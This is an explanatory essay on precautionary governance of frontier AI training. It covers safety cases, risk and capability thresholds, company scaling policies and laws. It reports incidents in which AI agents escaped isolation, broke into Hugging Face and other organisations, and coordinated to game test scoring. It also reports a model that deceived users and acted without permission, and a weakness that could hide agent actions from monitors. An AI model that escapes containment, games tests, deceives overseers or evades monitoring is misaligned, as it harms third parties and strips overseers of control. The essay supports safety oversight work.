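| Operational | How carefully the organisation works | Inspections of its security, safety culture and emergency plans |

One way to obtain behavioural evidence is a "sandwiching" experiment. A novice gives an AI system feedback as it learns a task, and an expert then checks whether it has learned to do the task correctly or only to give answers that look right to the novice. The novice stands in for people who will have to supervise a system that knows more than they do.

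The cognitive evidence could be more demanding. An examiner might give the developer 100 models, an unknown number of which obey instructions only when they infer that someone is watching. All 100 answer the examiner's questions identically, so the developer has to find the deceptive ones from their internal workings alone. A developer that failed would have little basis for claiming to recognise deception in a larger model. Passing would be encouraging but not conclusive, since deception that an examiner deliberately trains into a model may be easier to find than deception that arises by accident. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on models' inner mechanisms that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

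Operational evidence is the easiest to collect in advance. International teams already assess the safety culture of nuclear plants by watching staff at work, interviewing them and examining past decisions. Wasil and colleagues suggest similar assessments for AI companies, along with emergency plans that would let a government quickly halt a dangerous experiment. But a well-run company can still train a dangerous model, so this evidence isn't enough on its own to prove safety.

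### Safety cases

Test results show that a system is safe only if someone explains why they are enough, and in a safety case the developer has to give that explanation. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) assume that a system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly otherwise. Safety cases became popular after industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that companies could follow every design rule without asking whether the whole system was safe.

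A safety case has four parts, which Buhl and colleagues illustrate with a sketch for a widely available chat system:

- **Objective.** The chance that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million per year.
- **Argument.** The system is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries, because it lacks the abilities that a catastrophe would require.
- **Evidence.** Experts explain how they chose those abilities, and the developer supplies test results, reports from outsiders who tried to provoke the system, and a forecast of how much users could improve it.
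- **Scope.** The case covers one model with particular safeguards, and it expires once improvements exceed the forecast.

This evidence falls far short of this objective. Ord and colleagues' point about flawed safety arguments applies here too. If there is a 1% chance that the experts missed a route to catastrophe, and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster if they did, the risk is already 1 in 100,000 a year, a hundred times the limit. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be sufficient. To support a figure as low as 1 in 10 million, a developer would need several independent arguments, like those for the Large Hadron Collider.

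The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous also stops working as models improve. A developer would then have to argue that its safeguards will hold, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to show this reliably for much more dangerous systems.

Most discussions of safety cases concern release, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) includes deployment in its definition. But in some industries developers write the first version of a safety case before they build anything, and update it as they go. In a safety case for a training run, the developer would have to forecast what the model might be able to do by the end and show that the computers running it are secure. The developer would also have to name the points at which it will test the unfinished model, and the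 results that would stop the run.

OpenAI has accepted part of this idea. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. The documentation can include tests of the unfinished model, because the rule concerns continuing a run. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi isn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thinks fully implementing them would be a vast improvement on current practice.

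Some engineers distrust safety cases in any industry, because a long technical document can create false confidence and few people can review it properly. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. The developer chooses what to include, so the value of a safety case depends heavily on whether a reviewer with no stake in the project can demand more.

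### From risk limits to tests of ability

Affirmative safety requires a limit on risk, whereas AI companies have mostly set limits on what their models can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain how the two are related in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, that triggers stricter measures.

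A model's abilities are only a rough guide to its risk. A model that can design a toxin is more dangerous if thousands of strangers can use it than if only ten vetted chemists can, and more dangerous still if hospitals are unprepared. But a company can test a model's abilities much more reliably than it can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The computing power used in training is even easier to measure but is a rougher guide to risk, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to select models for closer inspection.

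They recommend that a company first decide how much risk of a given harm is acceptable, then describe how a model could cause that harm, and then work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit. In an example with invented numbers, the limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that a model under test escapes and causes a catastrophe.

| Step towards catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|
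| The model tries to leave its test environment during the year | 0.1 |
| The attempt succeeds | e |
| Staff fail to stop the escaped model in time | 0.01 |
| The model then causes a catastrophe | 0.1 |

The yearly risk is 0.1 × e × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001e, which is within the limit if e is at most 10%. The company can measure e by letting the model try to escape from a copy of the environment that has nothing valuable outside it. The capability threshold is therefore a 10% success rate. A model that escaped in 40% of attempts would pose four times the permitted risk. The company could then strengthen the environment, or it could improve its monitoring until staff missed only 1 in 1,000 escapes, which would reduce the risk to 4 in a million.

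The result is only as reliable as the other three numbers, which the company would largely have to guess. For example, if an escaped model were certain to cause a catastrophe, the capability threshold would have to be 1% instead of 10%. The steps also may not be independent, because a model skilled enough to break out is probably better at hiding from the staff.

Even so, Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in starting from risk. A company that sets its limit first can't later decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, as the Brookhaven committee could when it called its own result comfortable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets the company treat different dangers consistently. Without one, it might unknowingly tolerate ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons.

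Koessler and colleagues argue that, for now, decisions should rest mainly on capability thresholds, with risk thresholds only informing them. Exceeding a risk threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to stop the project. Koessler and colleagues limit the role of risk thresholds mainly because risk estimates are so unreliable. A company that knows the limit also has a motive to produce an estimate just below it. One remedy is to divide the path to disaster into steps and have different people estimate the probability of each, so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate.

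This advice fits badly with a literal reading of affirmative safety. If a developer must prove that the risk is below 1 in 100,000, and nobody can estimate such risks reliably, then no developer of a highly capable model can meet the requirement and the research stops. To avoid this, a regulator would have to accept good performance on capability tests instead of proof. That compromise is reasonable while models are clearly too weak to cause a catastrophe, but it becomes harder to defend as they approach the threshold, because the safety of the research then depends on guesses like those in the table.

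Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the risk limit, since the public bears the risk. They also warn against letting each company count only the risk it adds to what its rivals already create. Every company could then use its rivals' recklessness to excuse its own.

### The nuclear goal applied to AI

A regulator who wanted a ready-made limit could borrow the American safety goal for nuclear plants. Kadak (2008) gives that goal as a prompt-death risk of 5 in 10 million per year for people living within a mile of a plant.

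In a 2023 forecasting project, a group of sceptics gave a median estimate of 0.12% for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a more concerned group gave 20%. Here an existential catastrophe means human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation does not recover. To compare these forecasts with the nuclear goal, assume that the yearly risk r is the same in each of the 77 years from 2023 to 2100. If P is the chance of catastrophe over the whole period, then

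(1 − r)⁷⁷ = 1 − P

| | Chance by 2100 (P) | Chance per year (r) | Multiple of the nuclear goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear goal | 0.004% | 0.5 in a million | 1 |
| Sceptics | 0.12% | 16 in a million | About 30 |
| Concerned group | 20% | 2,900 in a million | Nearly 6,000 |

Even the sceptics' forecast is about 30 times too high to meet the goal. But the comparison is rough, for several reasons.

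An existential catastrophe could leave some people alive, for example if civilisation collapsed, so the average person's risk of death could be lower than the risk of catastrophe. AI could also kill many people without causing an existential catastrophe, which would raise the average person's risk.

The risk probably varies from year to year. Today's systems may pose almost none of it, and most may come in the decades when AI first surpasses human abilities. If all of the sceptics' 0.12% fell within 20 years, the yearly risk during that period would be about 120 times the goal.

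The nuclear goal also applies to a single plant, while the forecasts cover all AI developers together. If ten developers each contributed an equal share of the risk that the sceptics forecast, each would exceed the goal only about threefold. But the public would still face the combined risk, because a catastrophe caused by any of the ten could reach everyone, whereas few people live within a mile of even one reactor.

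The goal also doesn't depend on how many people die at once, though regulators often treat disasters with many victims separately. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the limits that different industries and countries set for accidents killing 1,000 people. Regulators accept yearly probabilities ranging from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for certain Swiss installations and tunnels. The sceptics' forecast for a far larger disaster is 16 times the highest of these figures. However, the British regulator does not call such a risk unacceptable until it reaches 1 in 10,000. So "the same standard as other industries" could mean any of a very wide range of limits.

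The largest omission is probably AI's benefits. The NRC also wants nuclear power to be no riskier than competing ways to generate electricity. General-purpose AI has no equivalent competitor, although narrow AI might provide some of the same benefits. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the sceptics' risk amounts to an average of about 125,000 deaths a year, fewer than the 170,000 people who now die every day. Anyone who expects AI to prevent even 1% of all deaths could accept that risk and reject the nuclear goal as far too strict. The concerned group's forecast amounts to more than 20 million deaths a year, over a third of the current yearly total, so the benefits would have to be enormous to justify it.

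### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

Many people would object that the forecasts are too unreliable to compare with anything, which Koessler and colleagues consider the main argument against risk thresholds. Forecasters have few past incidents to learn from, poorly understand why AI systems fail, and may overlook whole categories of danger. Neither companies nor governments have all the relevant information, because companies know the most about their models and governments know the most about terrorists and others who might misuse those models. Very small probabilities are especially hard to judge. The sceptics would have had to say 0.004% instead of 0.12% to meet the nuclear goal, and probably no one can tell the two apart by intuition.

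Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they start a large training run or release a model. A company that refuses to state a number has still set a standard, but nobody outside can see or challenge it. This is a good argument for making companies state their limits and explain their reasoning. But stating a limit does not make the risk estimates more accurate, and a precise-looking figure can make a guess seem more reliable than it is.

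In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark proposed the "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of AI. He wants AI companies to calculate it, and he thinks governments would be more willing to adopt common safety rules if several companies agreed on the result.

A very uncertain estimate can still be useful. A regulator who believed the concerned group's forecast could divide it by 1,000 and still find the risk well above the nuclear goal. The sceptics' forecast leaves much less room for error. If it is 30 times too high, which is quite possible for such a small number, AI already meets the goal. So the nuclear comparison gives sceptics a reason to examine their estimate more carefully, but it can't prove to them that AI research is too dangerous.

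### Learning by building

The AI researcher Pei Wang has a more basic objection to requiring proof of safety in advance. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he argues that a truly intelligent system will adapt and its goals will change with experience, so its designers can't fix them beforehand. He expects its safety to depend mostly on how people educate it, which they will learn to do by interacting with early systems, much as parents learn to bring up children. Wang concludes that researchers who don't know how to build such a system cannot know how to make it safe. He thinks that banning research because of "imaginary risks" does as much damage as risky research.

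Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an institute devoted to AI safety, asked whether Wang thought that only more research on all related topics could bring safety in every subject, and so whether people should also work hard to make Fouchier's bird flu virus even deadlier. He said he was not broadly comparing AI research with research on dangerous viruses. He also pointed to safety problems that researchers could study without first building an advanced system, such as how to work out what people want.

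The bird flu example refutes the general principle that more research always brings more safety, but not Wang's narrower claim about AI. Virologists can develop vaccines and track outbreaks without creating a deadlier virus because they have plenty of natural viruses to study. Advanced AI systems do not occur in nature, so researchers may be unable to learn some of what they need to know until they build one.

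Recent experience partly supports Wang. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), employees trying out a model designed for long tasks saw failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, used the failures to design new tests and safeguards, then restored limited access. The company probably would not have found those failures through theory alone. But in the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so learning by building can also harm people who never agreed to take part.

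Wang himself accepts that education can't guarantee safety, since even a well-meaning system may do damage in a situation it doesn't understand. If builders can't know in advance whether a system is safe, they have a strong reason to begin with systems too weak or too well contained to do much harm. In staged experiments, for example, a developer trains a small model, tests it, and trains a larger one only if the results stay within limits the developer set beforehand.

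In August 2026, OpenAI postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It restarted the large run at the end of the month. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company requires a safety review before a model can advance from research to use by employees, and again before it reaches the public.

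Staged experiments also make the burden of proof easier to meet. A developer only has to show that the next step is small enough and well enough protected, not that every future model will be safe. The burden can increase as models become more capable. Research on weak models could continue unless someone showed it to be dangerous, while a developer approaching a capability threshold would have to show that the next run was safe.

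The size of each increase in computing power matters because new abilities can appear unexpectedly as models grow. A developer that increases computing power tenfold at once can test the model only before and after. Four increases of about 80% each reach the same level and give the developer three more chances to stop. But each extra test takes time, and a company racing its rivals will be tempted to take larger steps.

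Starting small worked for recombinant DNA, but the RAND researchers thought it too dangerous for mirror life. AI research has so far resembled recombinant DNA more closely, since people have contained its failures and learned from them. It would resemble mirror life if a model could escape, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. A developer would need to detect those abilities early enough to stop.

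## What AI developers and governments require now

For now, AI developers mostly decide for themselves when a model is too dangerous to keep training. Anthropic published the first company policy on catastrophic AI risk in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these policies.

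### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic's first policy sorted AI models into levels, as biologists sort microbes. Level 1 systems, such as a chess program, posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe. Level 2 models showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help much with, for example, a biological weapon. Level 3 models would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Each level had its own safeguards. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated this promise.

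Anthropic could learn a model's level only by testing it, whereas a laboratory usually knows in advance which organism it is handling. The best tests also kept changing. In October 2024 the company replaced its fixed tests with a requirement to show that a model was still well short of the next threshold. It also extended the time between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its staff too little time to improve the tests.

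In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its Level 3 security standard to no longer require protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied Level 3 for the first time, to its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons threat it was concerned about would come from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards. This is plausible, but Anthropic didn't need anyone outside the company to agree before it changed the rule.

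### The pledge to pause becomes conditional

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its unconditional promise. Anthropic explains the change in the current version, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

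Four kinds of ability trigger stricter measures. They concern AI systems that could:

- help people with basic scientific training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- replace the rare specialists who could develop new ones;
- sabotage an organisation that relies heavily on them, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely;
- automate the work of large research teams, especially in AI itself.

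A model would cross Anthropic's research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because of automation, would also cross the threshold. For example, if a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that progress must actually speed up, so automation that only made up for a slowdown from other causes would not meet the second test, however much of the research AI was doing.

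The policy sets no numerical limit on risk. At each threshold a developer should make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, and Anthropic admits that companies may judge such arguments very differently. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks and whether their benefits justify them. Outside experts must review the report only if a model has crossed the research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and appoints some of its directors.

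Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on its competitors:

- **It is clearly ahead.** If it has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and no rival is close, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or loses its lead.
- **All its close rivals have strong safeguards.** Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.
- **A rival introduces one better safeguard at a reasonable cost.** Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

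None of these covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, the situation that led Anthropic to change the policy. In that case, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing but does not promise to.

GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow in practice. Zvi is more critical and argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both views can be right. Anthropic's argument is also sound within limits, but every company in a race can make it at the same time, as Koessler and colleagues warned. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to report when the total risk is high, even if its own share is small. Its board and trust must also approve any decision that rests mainly on comparisons with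 rivals.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A High model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and a Critical model could create new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires High models to have adequate safeguards before deployment, and Critical models to have them during development as well.

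An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Most of this framework's requirements applied at release. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had not yet classified any model as Critical, so the framework did not require the safeguards during development that might have prevented the breach. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

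Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a relevant threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. It also reviews large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. This version also covers models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down. The rule for internal use applies earlier than a check at release, but it does not set conditions for starting a training run.

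*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, reports that the company policies it compared set conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate. The company itself usually decides whether those conditions apply.

### What the 2026 breaches revealed

OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. METR investigated the Hugging Face breach and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were trying more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers.

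Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If a laboratory learned that a virus had escaped a week after the fact, when the first patient had already announced the infection, it would have lost its best chance to contain it.

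OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning training, the two activities it considered most dangerous. It acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it did not monitor every other use of models with tools.

Anthropic's breaches had a simpler cause. On 30 July, the company disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had misconfigured. The incidents dated back to April, and malicious software that one model wrote ran on 15 outside systems, according to the Anadolu Agency. In September, Reuters reported a fourth incident. The tests were meant to measure hacking ability, so the models' behaviour was less surprising than their access to real computers.

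Neither company's breaches caused a catastrophe, but they show that containment can fail through an unknown flaw or an ordinary mistake, and that a developer may not notice for days or months. They also undermine any safety estimate that treats 1,200 isolated agents as 1,200 independent risks, because once the agents could communicate, one agent's discovery could help all the others.

### The pauses

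Both companies stopped some of their research after the breaches. No regulator ordered them to, and they decided for themselves when to resume.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | When and why work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | The Hugging Face breach | Use of frontier models on research computers where they could run code or use tools with internet access | Case by case, under stricter isolation; much work was still waiting in mid-August |
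| OpenAI, August | The breach, and early evidence that its Astra model might have Critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | After OpenAI had strengthened its research environments and monitoring; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Announced a month after it disclosed its breaches | Outside tests of hacking ability, and the riskier forms of reinforcement learning | The pause in reinforcement learning lasted several weeks |
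| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet on 20 September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 1 October, after attacks by OpenAI's own agents had exposed weaknesses and staff had repaired them |

OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days in September after a configuration error gave a model limited internet access, which it used to query a public chatbot. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research environment. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, they found flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. After the repairs, OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out an undetected escape that takes more effort.

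Outsiders could not fully check the repairs. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. By late October, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

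Some delays did not follow a breach. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model deceived users more often than its predecessor and acted without permission. OpenAI still hopes to train future models from the same base, as Zvi notes, so the cancellation was more a product decision than a halt to research.

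### New rules for training

OpenAI's September proposal for safety cases would turn some of these improvised responses into regular procedure. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes how a run of reinforcement learning would proceed:

1. The training team explains in writing why the run is safe, covering how it will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it.
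2. Another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the team must respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If staff discover a problem that could invalidate the safety case, a plan to pause every affected run takes effect immediately.
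6. After a serious incident, OpenAI investigates the cause and publishes what it found.

The dissenting report plays a similar role to the red team that Ord and colleagues recommended for collider reviews, although its author works for the company whose argument is under review. Under the guidelines, developers should also record how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels that would block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model that loses rewards for revealing bad intentions may learn to conceal them.

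The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They also leave out pre-training. During pre-training, a model only predicts text and has no tools it could use to attack anyone, but this stage largely determines how capable it will become.

By November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases and had barred live internet access from frontier training. OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach showed that it should not rely on isolated test environments alone. It now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and it relies more on a model's good behaviour only once the model gains wider access. This resembles defence in depth in a reactor, as long as no single flaw can disable both the isolation and the monitoring.

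In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting suspicious activity. If the activity probably violated an important security boundary, staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after detection. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops research models' output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, another Chinese report. The control does not reduce the time people need to decide whether to give that order.

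### Limits on superintelligence

At the end of November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its model passed a limit. Society could raise the limits as safety methods improved. They argue that even a well-behaved system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

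They would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. An advantage of this measure is that developers can track it throughout pre-training, before a model has any tools.

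Perplexity is a poor measure of danger by itself, so OpenAI would combine it with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's private code.

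The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to establish a joint standards body by early 2027, which could at least decide how to measure the limits. OpenAI says that pausing its own training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Common rules would reduce this problem only if someone could check that every company followed them.

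### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest binding rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

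However, the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, fills part of this gap because it calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life. A company that never sells its most capable model and uses it only for research could still avoid most of the Act's requirements.

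American state laws cover internal use more fully. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from their own use of models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Most incidents the law defines as critical involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. It is therefore unclear whether a developer would have to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

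New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois legislators have also taken up a frontier AI bill, SB 315. The California and New York laws mainly require companies to disclose their plans and follow them. Neither gives officials the power to license training runs.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law and the EU Act. Its risk process covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal ones only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI can change those practices without legislators' consent.

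The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce the accord, but it may still have some effect. OpenAI cited it when it signed agreements with four outside evaluators in November, as Zvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

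### A call for prohibition

Some people want governments to go much further. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did people as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

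The statement puts the entire burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. The recommendation against mirror life does the same, and it also has no end date. But biologists can define a mirror bacterium exactly, while AI researchers have no agreed test for superintelligence and might not recognise the training run that would produce it. The ban would therefore need a trigger that comes earlier and is easier to measure, such as OpenAI's proposed limits. Someone would also have to decide when scientists had reached a consensus. If a few determined sceptics could prevent one indefinitely, the ban would be permanent, and people would lose whatever benefits a safe system could bring.

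OpenAI accepts a similar principle for a narrower activity. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, "unless and until it can be done safely". It adds that the decision should depend on human control and informed democratic choices. Neither OpenAI nor the Future of Life Institute says how low the risk would have to be.

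### AI, laboratories and reactors compared

Leading AI developers now follow some version of all five parts of a precautionary standard. They differ most from nuclear operators in who judges the evidence and who can stop the work. The table compares them with a licensed American power reactor and an American laboratory that handles level 4 organisms, such as Ebola virus.

| Part | Leading AI developers | Level 4 laboratory | Licensed power reactor |
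|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Mostly a company's own finding that a model has reached a capability threshold; for some legal duties, the computing power used in training | The known or suspected danger of the organism, before work begins | Any plan to build or run a power reactor |
| **Burden of proof** | The developer makes its case mainly to its own executives; outsiders review some of the evidence | The laboratory must satisfy its biosafety committee and, for the most tightly regulated pathogens, federal inspectors | The operator must satisfy an independent national regulator |
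| **Acceptable risk** | No common numerical limit; companies use terms such as "strong argument" | No general numerical limit; reviewers judge each project, and federal funding rules prohibit some work outright | Numerical goals, including core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, alongside detailed safety rules |
| **Protective measures** | Isolated computers, monitoring, security and training for good behaviour; these vary by company | Sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits, filtered air and decontamination | Several physical barriers, backup cooling and evacuation plans |
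| **Stopping and resuming** | The company usually decides both, sometimes with automatic pauses | The institution can halt work, and federal officials can suspend permission to hold the most tightly regulated pathogens | Automatic systems can shut down the reactor, and the regulator can order a shutdown or withdraw the licence |

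## How comparisons with narrow AI mislead

Perhaps one reason AI developers face less outside control than reactor operators is that AI, unlike nuclear power, has had no disasters. AI's long clean record comes mostly from narrow systems such as spam filters, route planners and chess programs, so people who treat it as evidence about general-purpose AI may be too easily reassured. Others see a machine beat a world champion at one game and wrongly conclude, with alarm or excitement, that general intelligence is close.

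### What a clean record proves

Suppose that companies have put 1,000 AI systems into use and none has caused a disaster. If every deployment had the same probability p of ending in disaster, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which such luck would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

The upper limit on the disaster rate is about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For n deployments, the limit is roughly 3/n, the same shortcut used earlier for laboratory infections, which statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate could be zero, or high enough that we should expect about 30 disasters in the next 10,000 deployments.

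Medical researchers apply the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Nobody would overlook a catastrophe, but developers can overlook smaller warnings, as Anthropic did when its models' break-ins went undisclosed for months.

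The rule also assumes that all cases are of the same kind. If 990 of the 1,000 systems were narrow and ten were agents that could run code and use the internet, the agents' record would consist of ten cases.

| Deployments without a disaster | Highest disaster rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 0 | 100% |

The rule of three is inaccurate below about 30 cases, so the 26% comes from solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 directly. The last row applies to a model with abilities that no earlier model had. A record of different systems isn't a good reason to think such a model is safe, though there may be other reasons that are good.

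Engineers who design safety equipment for industrial plants already restrict arguments based on past use. The international standards they follow sometimes let a company justify a component by showing that it is "proven in use". According to The 61508 Association's *Technical Guide Proven in Use* (2023), the company needs records of the hours in use, data that separate dangerous failures from safe ones, and evidence that the new application is clearly comparable.

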